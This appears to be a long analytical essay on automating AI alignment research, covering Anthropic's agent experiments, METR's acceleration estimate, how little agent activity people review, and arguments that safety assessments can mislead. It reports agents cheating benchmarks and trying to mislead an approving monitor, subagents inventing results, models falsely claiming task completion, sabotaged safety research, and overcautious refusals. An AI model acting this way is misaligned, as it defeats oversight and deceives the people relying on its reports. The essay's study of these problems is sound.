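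The methods also lowered scores on a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Scores fell after training for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The ability check allowed these losses because, with only 200 questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would hesitate to release a model that had become more honest but noticeably worse at following instructions.

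Anthropic first published the study under a title saying that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later version omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

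The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents worked for the full 6.4 hours, overtaking the best human idea cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the chips on which the agents trained their methods.

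The people never saw their results, so they could not improve their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and improved every benchmark, but a researcher who had seen such a result could have adjusted the training and tried again. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The agents' best scores also partly reflect luck, because the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

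In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of the agents' lead over people depends heavily on which methods are compared. On average, the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see these results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. In that division, people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

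The test of human guidance was fairer. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. In a further test on jailbreaks, seven teams received one human idea, seven received five different ideas, and seven received none. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, but the variety had disappeared after about 20 methods. The teams with no guidance finished slightly ahead.

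This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that different starting points helped a great deal. But they compared only one team of each kind, so part of the difference they found may be due to chance. Chen's agents also began with a thorough guide to the literature, which already contained many human ideas, so Chen's result suggests only that agents don't need an experienced researcher to choose among known approaches to a well-defined problem.

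For each alignment failure, the agents mostly used the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer one answer to another. Both approaches were already prominent in the literature. When Chen and colleagues had a judge reject methods that were not surprising enough, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. The novel method did much better than the usual one in audits for power seeking but worse in audits for sycophancy. Converging on one approach was therefore not clearly a mistake, though it may have led the agents to miss a better method in at least one case.

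### What additional attempts achieved

The leaderboards also show roughly how much further labour adds once people have chosen the problem and how to score it. Averaged over the ten failures, the best score reached about four-fifths of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

The later gains may have been worth even less than they appeared. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on two leaderboards, using a ten-point scale on which lower is safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, a middling method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement in audit scores had come by the middle of the leaderboard. The audits covered only four methods from each leaderboard, so they can't rule out slow but continuing gains. The small models may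 also have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them.

Two longer runs used larger models and audited ten kinds of behaviour at once. These only partly matched the original ten failures. They included deception and sycophancy, but also self-harm and child safety. In each run, 12 agents worked for a week. In the first, the score reached 17.1 out of 100 after a day and 21.6 by the end of the week. In the second, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later attempts beat it. Some methods scored higher, but mostly with models that had become too cautious. One method in the first run scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused more harmless requests than before.

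A surge of agents could work through such a search much faster, but some of the speedup would be lost because later methods build on earlier ones and can't all be tried at once. Once the scores stop rising, or stop corresponding to safer behaviour, adding agents won't help without a better measure. Wen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiment, and expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

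### Cheating, and a test on a stronger model

In the main experiment, a second monitor checked 1,601 attempts for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some agents did more than one of these things. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none of the reported methods came from them.

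The true rate could be higher, since these agents often wrote down their plans and a more secretive agent might go undetected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the long-term plan of having an AI system help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap in Petri audits of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72 per cent.

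The result is impressive for so little data, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Sonnet 5 selected its examples using the same audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The early version had already received some alignment training. The successor was also not much stronger, since the two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. The experiment shows that a model can produce useful alignment training for another model of similar ability. It doesn't show whether this would work with a larger difference in ability, or whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

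### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and elsewhere, gave agents much less information to work from. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and had an agent try to answer each one. People who had written those papers graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge whether the agent had made progress.

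One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when data have changed in ways that a model for tabular data was not prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional compute credits.

The agents handled the engineering better than most of the collaborators had expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before seeing the results, nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

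Both papers nonetheless received clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' initial ideas, but abandoned most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that a whole class of methods would not work.

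The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the main result. More labour of the same kind would probably have produced a longer paper with the same weaknesses.

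The agents were fairly honest about their results, even when their research was poor. The graders complained about bad choices of data and unsupported conclusions, but a review of the logs found no case in which an agent hid or falsified results to make its paper more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents also gave up their more marketable claims when tests went against them.

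Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. One grader, David Africa, had already argued that strategic judgement was in short supply, and some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But grader bias is unlikely to fully explain the complaints, since the AI reviewers made many of the same ones. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on the question about data, although it used its whole budget and found more realistic test data. The instructions may have contributed, because agents had to write a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

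### Research taste when the problem is fixed

The agents' failure could come from bad judgement about experiments or from trouble deciding what would count as an answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement about experiments separately. Its benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Most are closer to capabilities research than to alignment research.

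In each task, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming so that good programming can't hide poor research choices. The model has 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how much computing time someone needs to reach a given score:

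compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. In the earlier formulas, this kind of taste would act like extra computing power rather than extra labour, so it could help a field where researchers are already waiting for chips.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less computing, but are improving more slowly at surpassing it.

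Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on this benchmark, so it chose experiments nearly as well as the best expert when people had supplied the problem and the score. The uncertainty is large and the tasks are different, but the comparison tentatively suggests that the agents struggled largely with deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach.

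Another test in the same study supports this. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, so the models had to find their own ways to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score available, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

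Models had weaknesses even on tasks with a clear score. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for improvement. The weak tests in the rejected papers suggest similar carelessness about how much evidence a conclusion needs.

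Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models and found that none used a genuinely new component. None of the human submissions did either. Most good submissions combined or adapted known techniques. The lack of invention may therefore be due more to the tasks or the time limit than to a difference in ability between people and models.

TasteVal does not measure the choice of problem, which is the part of taste that matters most in the dispute between Leike and Africa. Another benchmark, *rTaste* (2026), comes closer to measuring it by giving agents a published paper and letting them choose what to test next.

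### What nobody has tested yet

The evidence is most favourable for direct alignment work. Agents can produce training data and methods that reduce known kinds of misbehaviour, at least in small models and in one early version of a production model. In empirical research, they are very effective at finding methods when people supply several good measures, but much less effective at designing a convincing study by themselves. The finding about study design could soon be out of date, because the two rejected papers came from models that newer ones have overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more questions.

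There is hardly any experimental evidence on conceptual work. In both of Anthropic's studies, people decided which problem mattered and how to measure success before the agents began. Nobody asked the agents to find a failure that has no benchmark, or to say whether a low deception score would mean anything for a much more capable model.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), proposes a benchmark that would cover many kinds of safety research and let AI companies compete to build the best research assistant. It does not exist yet, although smaller benchmarks cover particular areas, such as AuditBench for techniques used in alignment audits. Researchers could use the proposed benchmark to decide which tasks to give to which model. It might also expose models that deliberately do safety research badly, which frmsaul says OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing. But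 the proposal is for tasks with numerical scores, and frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which scores matter.

No experiment has yet varied the amount of AI labour and measured the effect on alignment research. Anthropic's teams had a handful of agents each, and neither study gave the same problem to teams of different sizes. Such an experiment could randomly assign no agents, ten agents or a hundred to each of 30 questions that alignment researchers were about to study. The human teams would have equal time and computing power, and would have to define their own measures of success. Experts would then grade the work without knowing how many agents had taken part. Each team would also predict how the next generation of models would behave, which would test its understanding against a measure it had not chosen.

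A large AI company could afford such an experiment, though it would be expensive. Running a hundred agents continuously for a month would cost about $290,000 at Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour per agent, or about $1.6 million at Wen and colleagues' rate, which includes the computing power for training. For the ten questions that received a hundred agents each, the total would be about $3 million to $16 million.

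## What has been observed where AI research labour has already grown

AI companies already use far more than a hundred agents on their research, although they have no comparison group. Software developers and mathematicians have also gained a great deal of AI labour. Some figures are now available for all three on how much of the extra work led to a finished result, such as a better model, a program that people use or a correct proof.

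### What the companies count

Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside AI companies. Most of what these companies have published describes how much work AI agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

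*Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. It also has an index of how much of the work Claude does, using a scale proposed by researchers at Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve.

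By August, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or above. Claude led 26 per cent of it, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a shift in how the models rate could be mistaken for a change in how people work.

The index measures who does the work, not how much gets done or how good it is. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people and agents do together.

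Anthropic also reports that by November Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. This is closer to a count of accepted work, because somebody or something has to approve code before it is merged. But Claude's share could rise without the company producing any more software, if staff wrote less code themselves.

OpenAI's *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier* (November 2026) instead reports a ratio of 5.7 workdays of agent effort to every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 6.7 times the research labour that its staff provide alone. However, the agent effort presumably includes failed attempts and jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Pistillo and colleagues, citing an earlier OpenAI post, say it is uncertain how measures of this kind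 relate to research progress.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

The most extensive outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its four contributors include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who had both worked on economic models of AI research. The team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

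METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved. Model improvement is a product of research, so it is a better measure of what the extra labour achieved than a count of agents. Anthropic combines each model's benchmark results into a single score, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

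The data included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The result surprised some close observers, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

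The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Reasonable choices of method change the estimate, as they did for the 29 teams that studied red cards. The 1.4 figure might mean that part of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic, or it might reflect an uneven comparison, since the data presumably lacked other companies' newest internal models.

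METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People remained in charge of the research, and much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. This fits the Amdahl's law calculation, in which the work that Claude leads could not have produced such a large gain by itself.

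Employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar surveys.

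Even if the answers were accurate, a company whose employees each did 12 times as much would not necessarily improve its models 12 times as fast. The parallelisation penalty would reduce the gain, and some of the extra work would be on tasks that employees previously skipped because they weren't worth the time.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions,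 but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company's own figures may therefore overstate how much useful work agents do or understate how fast that work is changing the company.

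### How much of the work people read

Pistillo and colleagues infer from separate company documents that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity at AI companies. OpenAI's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026) implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of its coding agents' work went to a person for review.

AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of these, according to the company's August risk report. Anthropic's document on measuring the pace of development gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts in every thousand. The monitors must therefore screen between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most about one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

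These figures count only reviews for sabotage and other dangerous behaviour, so people may still look at some of the other 999,999. Researchers who set an agent to work, for example, may well read its results. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that public data mostly concerns safety monitoring. The figures don't measure how much of the agents' research people check for quality.

The published numbers also don't measure how well reviewers find problems. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists standards for reviewers' reliability as future work. Response speed is slightly better documented. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

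People also slow the agents down in ordinary work. *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026) reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, each session could finish its work in a fifth of the time. Anthropic as a whole would gain less, because a person who runs several sessions may be busy throughout while the sessions they are not attending to wait. The waiting time may also include sessions left open overnight.

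If the count of 30,000 agents included waiting sessions, only about 6,000 would be active at any moment. But the figures come from different documents, and an agent in one may not be the same as a session in the other.

The sessions clearly spend part of their waiting time on human checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Yet The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. Both can be true if Anthropic can reduce the waiting by requiring less human approval. There are signs that some approval is already superficial. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, Anthropic warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If approval has become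 easier to get, accepting code faster is only partly a research gain.

### Where alignment research appears in the figures

None of the companies' measures separates alignment research from capabilities research. Anthropic published its index only as totals for all AI research and development, and OpenAI's ratio covers its whole research organisation. METR measured how well models perform well-specified tasks, so the acceleration it found is in capabilities. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the assessment.

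The 30,000 agents could therefore include many that work on alignment or hardly any, though some AI labour certainly goes into making AI safer. Pistillo and colleagues cite company documents in which AI agents generate data and environments for testing other models, then filter and analyse the results. The monitors screen tens of millions of transcripts a week, more than any human team could read. This is a very large amount of safety labour, but monitoring mainly catches bad behaviour in systems that the company already runs. Screening more transcripts does not by itself explain why an agent misbehaved or how to train a successor that won't.

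Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish automation levels for each category of task, partly because a company-wide average could hide a line of research that agents already run from end to end. Separate figures for alignment would be just as useful, because a high average could hide an alignment team whose agents mostly do routine engineering while people do all the conceptual work. Anthropic already rates individual pieces of work to calculate its index, so it could probably produce such a breakdown fairly easily.

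### More code than software

Outside the AI companies, the clearest growth in AI labour has been in programming. By mid-2026 GitHub, the main website on which developers share code, was processing 275 million commits (recorded changes to a program) a week, according to The Next Web. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made 2.6 million public commits a week, or about 4.5 per cent of all public ones. A commit may be a new feature or the correction of a typing error, so these counts don't measure how much work was done.

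A pull request is a little closer to finished work, because it is a change that a developer submits for others to approve. He et al. (July 2026) reported that pull requests doubled under a mandate to use AI. A mandate gives a better comparison than voluntary use, since early adopters may already be more productive than their colleagues. But developers who know their managers want to see more activity can split the same work into smaller requests.

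Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent while releases rose by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A release is a version of a program that its developers consider ready for others to use. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

By the highest figure for activity, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Some of that coding may have improved the programs in ways that a count of releases misses, or gone into projects that the developers never finished. Before releasing code, developers also have to decide what users need, test that everything works together and fix what doesn't, and AI may have helped much less with these steps.

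Downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that the extra releases were less useful on average or that people already had enough software. Alignment research has similar stages. An agent can produce more experiments (activity) and the team can finish more papers (releases), but other researchers may not use the findings (downloads), and a count of papers would not show this.

### Proofs that a computer can check

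In mathematics, a computer can do the checking that slows down software and AI research. In January 2026 an AI system settled one of the many problems posed by Paul Erdős with a proof in Lean, the language that the Equational Theories Project had used. By the end of June, a ledger maintained by volunteers listed dozens of open problems that AI had fully resolved, according to *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026).

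OpenAI went much further in September, when it announced a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

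Lean checks the final argument, so people can trust the proof without reading all that. They only have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the right one. Formal acceptance by mathematicians will still take time. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize only if a published solution has won general acceptance after at least two years.

This is the best evidence so far that a sudden and very large increase in AI labour can produce an important result within days. It doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. A hundred agents might have found the same proof in a few weeks, or a single agent might have found it after a lucky start.

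In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They came from the same unreleased model, and many had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

A Lean proof spares an expert most of the work of checking a manuscript. Without Lean proofs, an expert who needed two weeks per manuscript would take about 28 years to check all 722. The informal manuscripts may be just as good, but until experts have read them, they are more like proposed results than established ones. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, but mathematicians haven't necessarily accepted them all, even those with formal proofs, because a correct theorem can be trivial or already known.

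### Research outside mathematics

AI had little visible effect on the amount of research in most other fields, at least until the end of 2025. Fourie followed 2,279 scientists who lead research groups, using 36,186 papers they had posted online before peer review. He scored how much each scientist's earlier work depended on physical tasks such as laboratory experiments. He reasoned that if AI was replacing or multiplying research labour, scientists who mainly use computers should have changed first.

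He found no detectable difference between the two kinds of scientist in authors per paper or in papers per scientist per year. A provisional extension to June 2026 also showed no effect on the number of authors.

The obvious explanation is that few of these scientists were using capable agents. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, 20 per cent used coding agents regularly, and use had begun to surge only in late December. Fourie therefore treats his result as a baseline for later comparisons. His method would also miss any effect that was the same for laboratory scientists and those who work at computers.

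Fourie also cites an article in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues (2026), who found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and become project leaders earlier, though early adopters may have been more ambitious to begin with. The article's title, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, also suggests a drawback. The narrowing resembles how neural networks came to dominate AI research after benchmarks had rewarded them.

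### How much of the extra work became results

The available figures measure different things, but the same gap appears in several of them:

| Setting | AI labour or activity | Finished results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff with the best internal model report being about 12 times as productive | Models improve about 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks |
| OpenAI | 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday | No matching measure of research progress |
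| Software | Up to 2.8 times as much coding activity | 1.3 times as many releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads |
| The Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | One machine-checked proof |
| Scientists in many fields, to 2025 | Few regular users of coding agents | No detectable change in papers per scientist |

The figures for Anthropic and for software imply exponents on labour, as Forethought's interviews do. If 12 times the individual productivity made models improve 1.9 times as fast, the exponent is about 0.26. If 2.8 times the coding activity produced 1.3 times the releases, the exponent is about 0.25. In both cases, doubling the work would yield only about 20 per cent more results. Both values fall between the 0.1 and 0.44 implied by what the five AI researchers expected in 2024.

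The close agreement is probably a coincidence. The 12-fold figure was self-reported in autumn 2026, whereas the 1.9 measures progress over a whole year, during most of which the models were weaker. If individual productivity actually rose fourfold over that year, the exponent would be about 0.46. The software estimate uses the largest increase in activity that Demirer and colleagues found, so the typical exponent could also be higher. The calculations support little more than the conclusion that results have grown, but much less than activity.

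Mathematics is the main exception, apparently because results can be checked easily and reliably. As in Foldit, one success is enough, and failed attempts take up nobody's time. But someone has to state the problem exactly first, as happened with Navier–Stokes long before there were AI agents to work on it.

Anthropic's acceleration is a less obvious exception. Its models improved on tasks with clear answers. METR's evidence doesn't establish how far the improvement extends to less well-defined work, and McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Alignment teams can expect similar gains where they have a good automatic test. For the rest of their work, the record of software developers may be a better guide to the gains they can expect.

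## Whether the extra research could be checked

Where alignment research can't be tested automatically, people have to judge it themselves. If they judge it badly, a labour surge could leave them with a lot of convincing work that supports the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every agent is trying to help. Deliberate sabotage by agents would make the research even harder to check.

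### How a safety assessment could mislead its readers

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The research goes into a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new agents are to be secretly pursuing their own goals. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new agents to work, partly on assessing their successors. Their argument concerns the possibility that developers fail to align the new agents but think they have succeeded. This would be worse than finding no way to align them, because developers would then know they had failed.

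Its first premise is that researchers can study a model's alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, so someone has to judge what the results imply about the model itself.

The second premise is that people are systematically bad at such decisions and at combining many results into one estimate, which makes these tasks hard to supervise. The evidence comes mostly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Such cases show that a whole field can be wrong for a long time, but not how often this happens.

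The third premise concerns which errors remain after review. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training discourages mistakes that reviewers can recognise but rewards whatever looks right to them, including mistakes they can't recognise. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can recognise 90, and training removes all 90. The reports are much better, but reviewers can't recognise any of the 10 remaining mistakes and may conclude that none are left.

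Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and behave accordingly. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Later agents may use arguments that people can't follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that relied on it. Reviewers who already read only a tiny fraction of what agents do will also be under pressure to hurry.

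Present models make many errors, but people can catch most of them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. The testers could recognise any claim of success as false because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would have no such prior knowledge when checking a report that a new model is safe.

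The last premise is that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error to correct their mistakes. Researchers in other sciences can correct bad judgements because later experiments expose them, quickly in physics and less reliably in psychology. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, researchers may not discover the mistake until a misaligned system does serious harm.

This premise is true of some mistakes but not all. When larger models reversed several of the trends that won the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers learned they had been wrong without anyone coming to harm. Alignment researchers can correct many errors this way while models are still too weak to be dangerous, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument therefore applies mainly to errors that first appear in a system capable of serious harm. How worried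 one should be depends heavily on how many errors are of that sort, which is unknown.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound, because the studies can share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe and all assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters.

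Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned. If it is aligned, a paper about it is certain to be reassuring. If it is misaligned, a paper still has a 50 per cent chance of being reassuring, because the methods are imperfect. Ten papers appear, and all are reassuring. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is misaligned is now:

0.2 × q / (0.2 × q + 0.8)

Here q is the probability that a misaligned model would get ten reassuring papers. If the papers are independent, q is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.001. The chance of misalignment then falls to about 0.02 per cent, or one in 4,000.

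Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, they are reassuring whatever the model is like. Then:

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101

The chance of misalignment is now about 2.5 per cent, or one in 40. Anyone who took the papers to be independent would underestimate the risk a hundredfold. More papers of the same kind would hardly help:

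| Reassuring papers | Chance of misalignment if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

However many more papers rely on the same assumption, they can't bring the figure in the last column below 2.4 per cent, because they can't rule out that the assumption is false. Other kinds of research could. If somebody tested the assumption and reduced the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the original ten papers would bring the chance of misalignment down to about 0.3 per cent. If five of the ten had relied on a different assumption, equally doubtful and unrelated to the first, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent. A labour surge could therefore achieve very little or a great deal, depending on whether the extra researchers repeat the existing approach or question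 it.

The example is easier than real cases because its shared assumption is explicit. In practice, researchers may not notice that they share an assumption, and the links between their studies can change without warning. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. Agents that run on the same model also share its training data and any biases from the rewards used to train it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents mostly used one approach to each alignment failure.

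Developers could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers. But if an agent chooses those papers, people have to trust its judgement about what matters.

### Is alignment research ordinary science?

Joe Carlsmith, whose plan begins by automating empirical alignment research, is more hopeful that the research can be checked. He thinks much of it resembles biology or physics, where people have a fairly good record of telling sound work from unsound. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI-generated science. By the time agents can do other sciences reliably, he expects people to be able to use them for empirical alignment research too.

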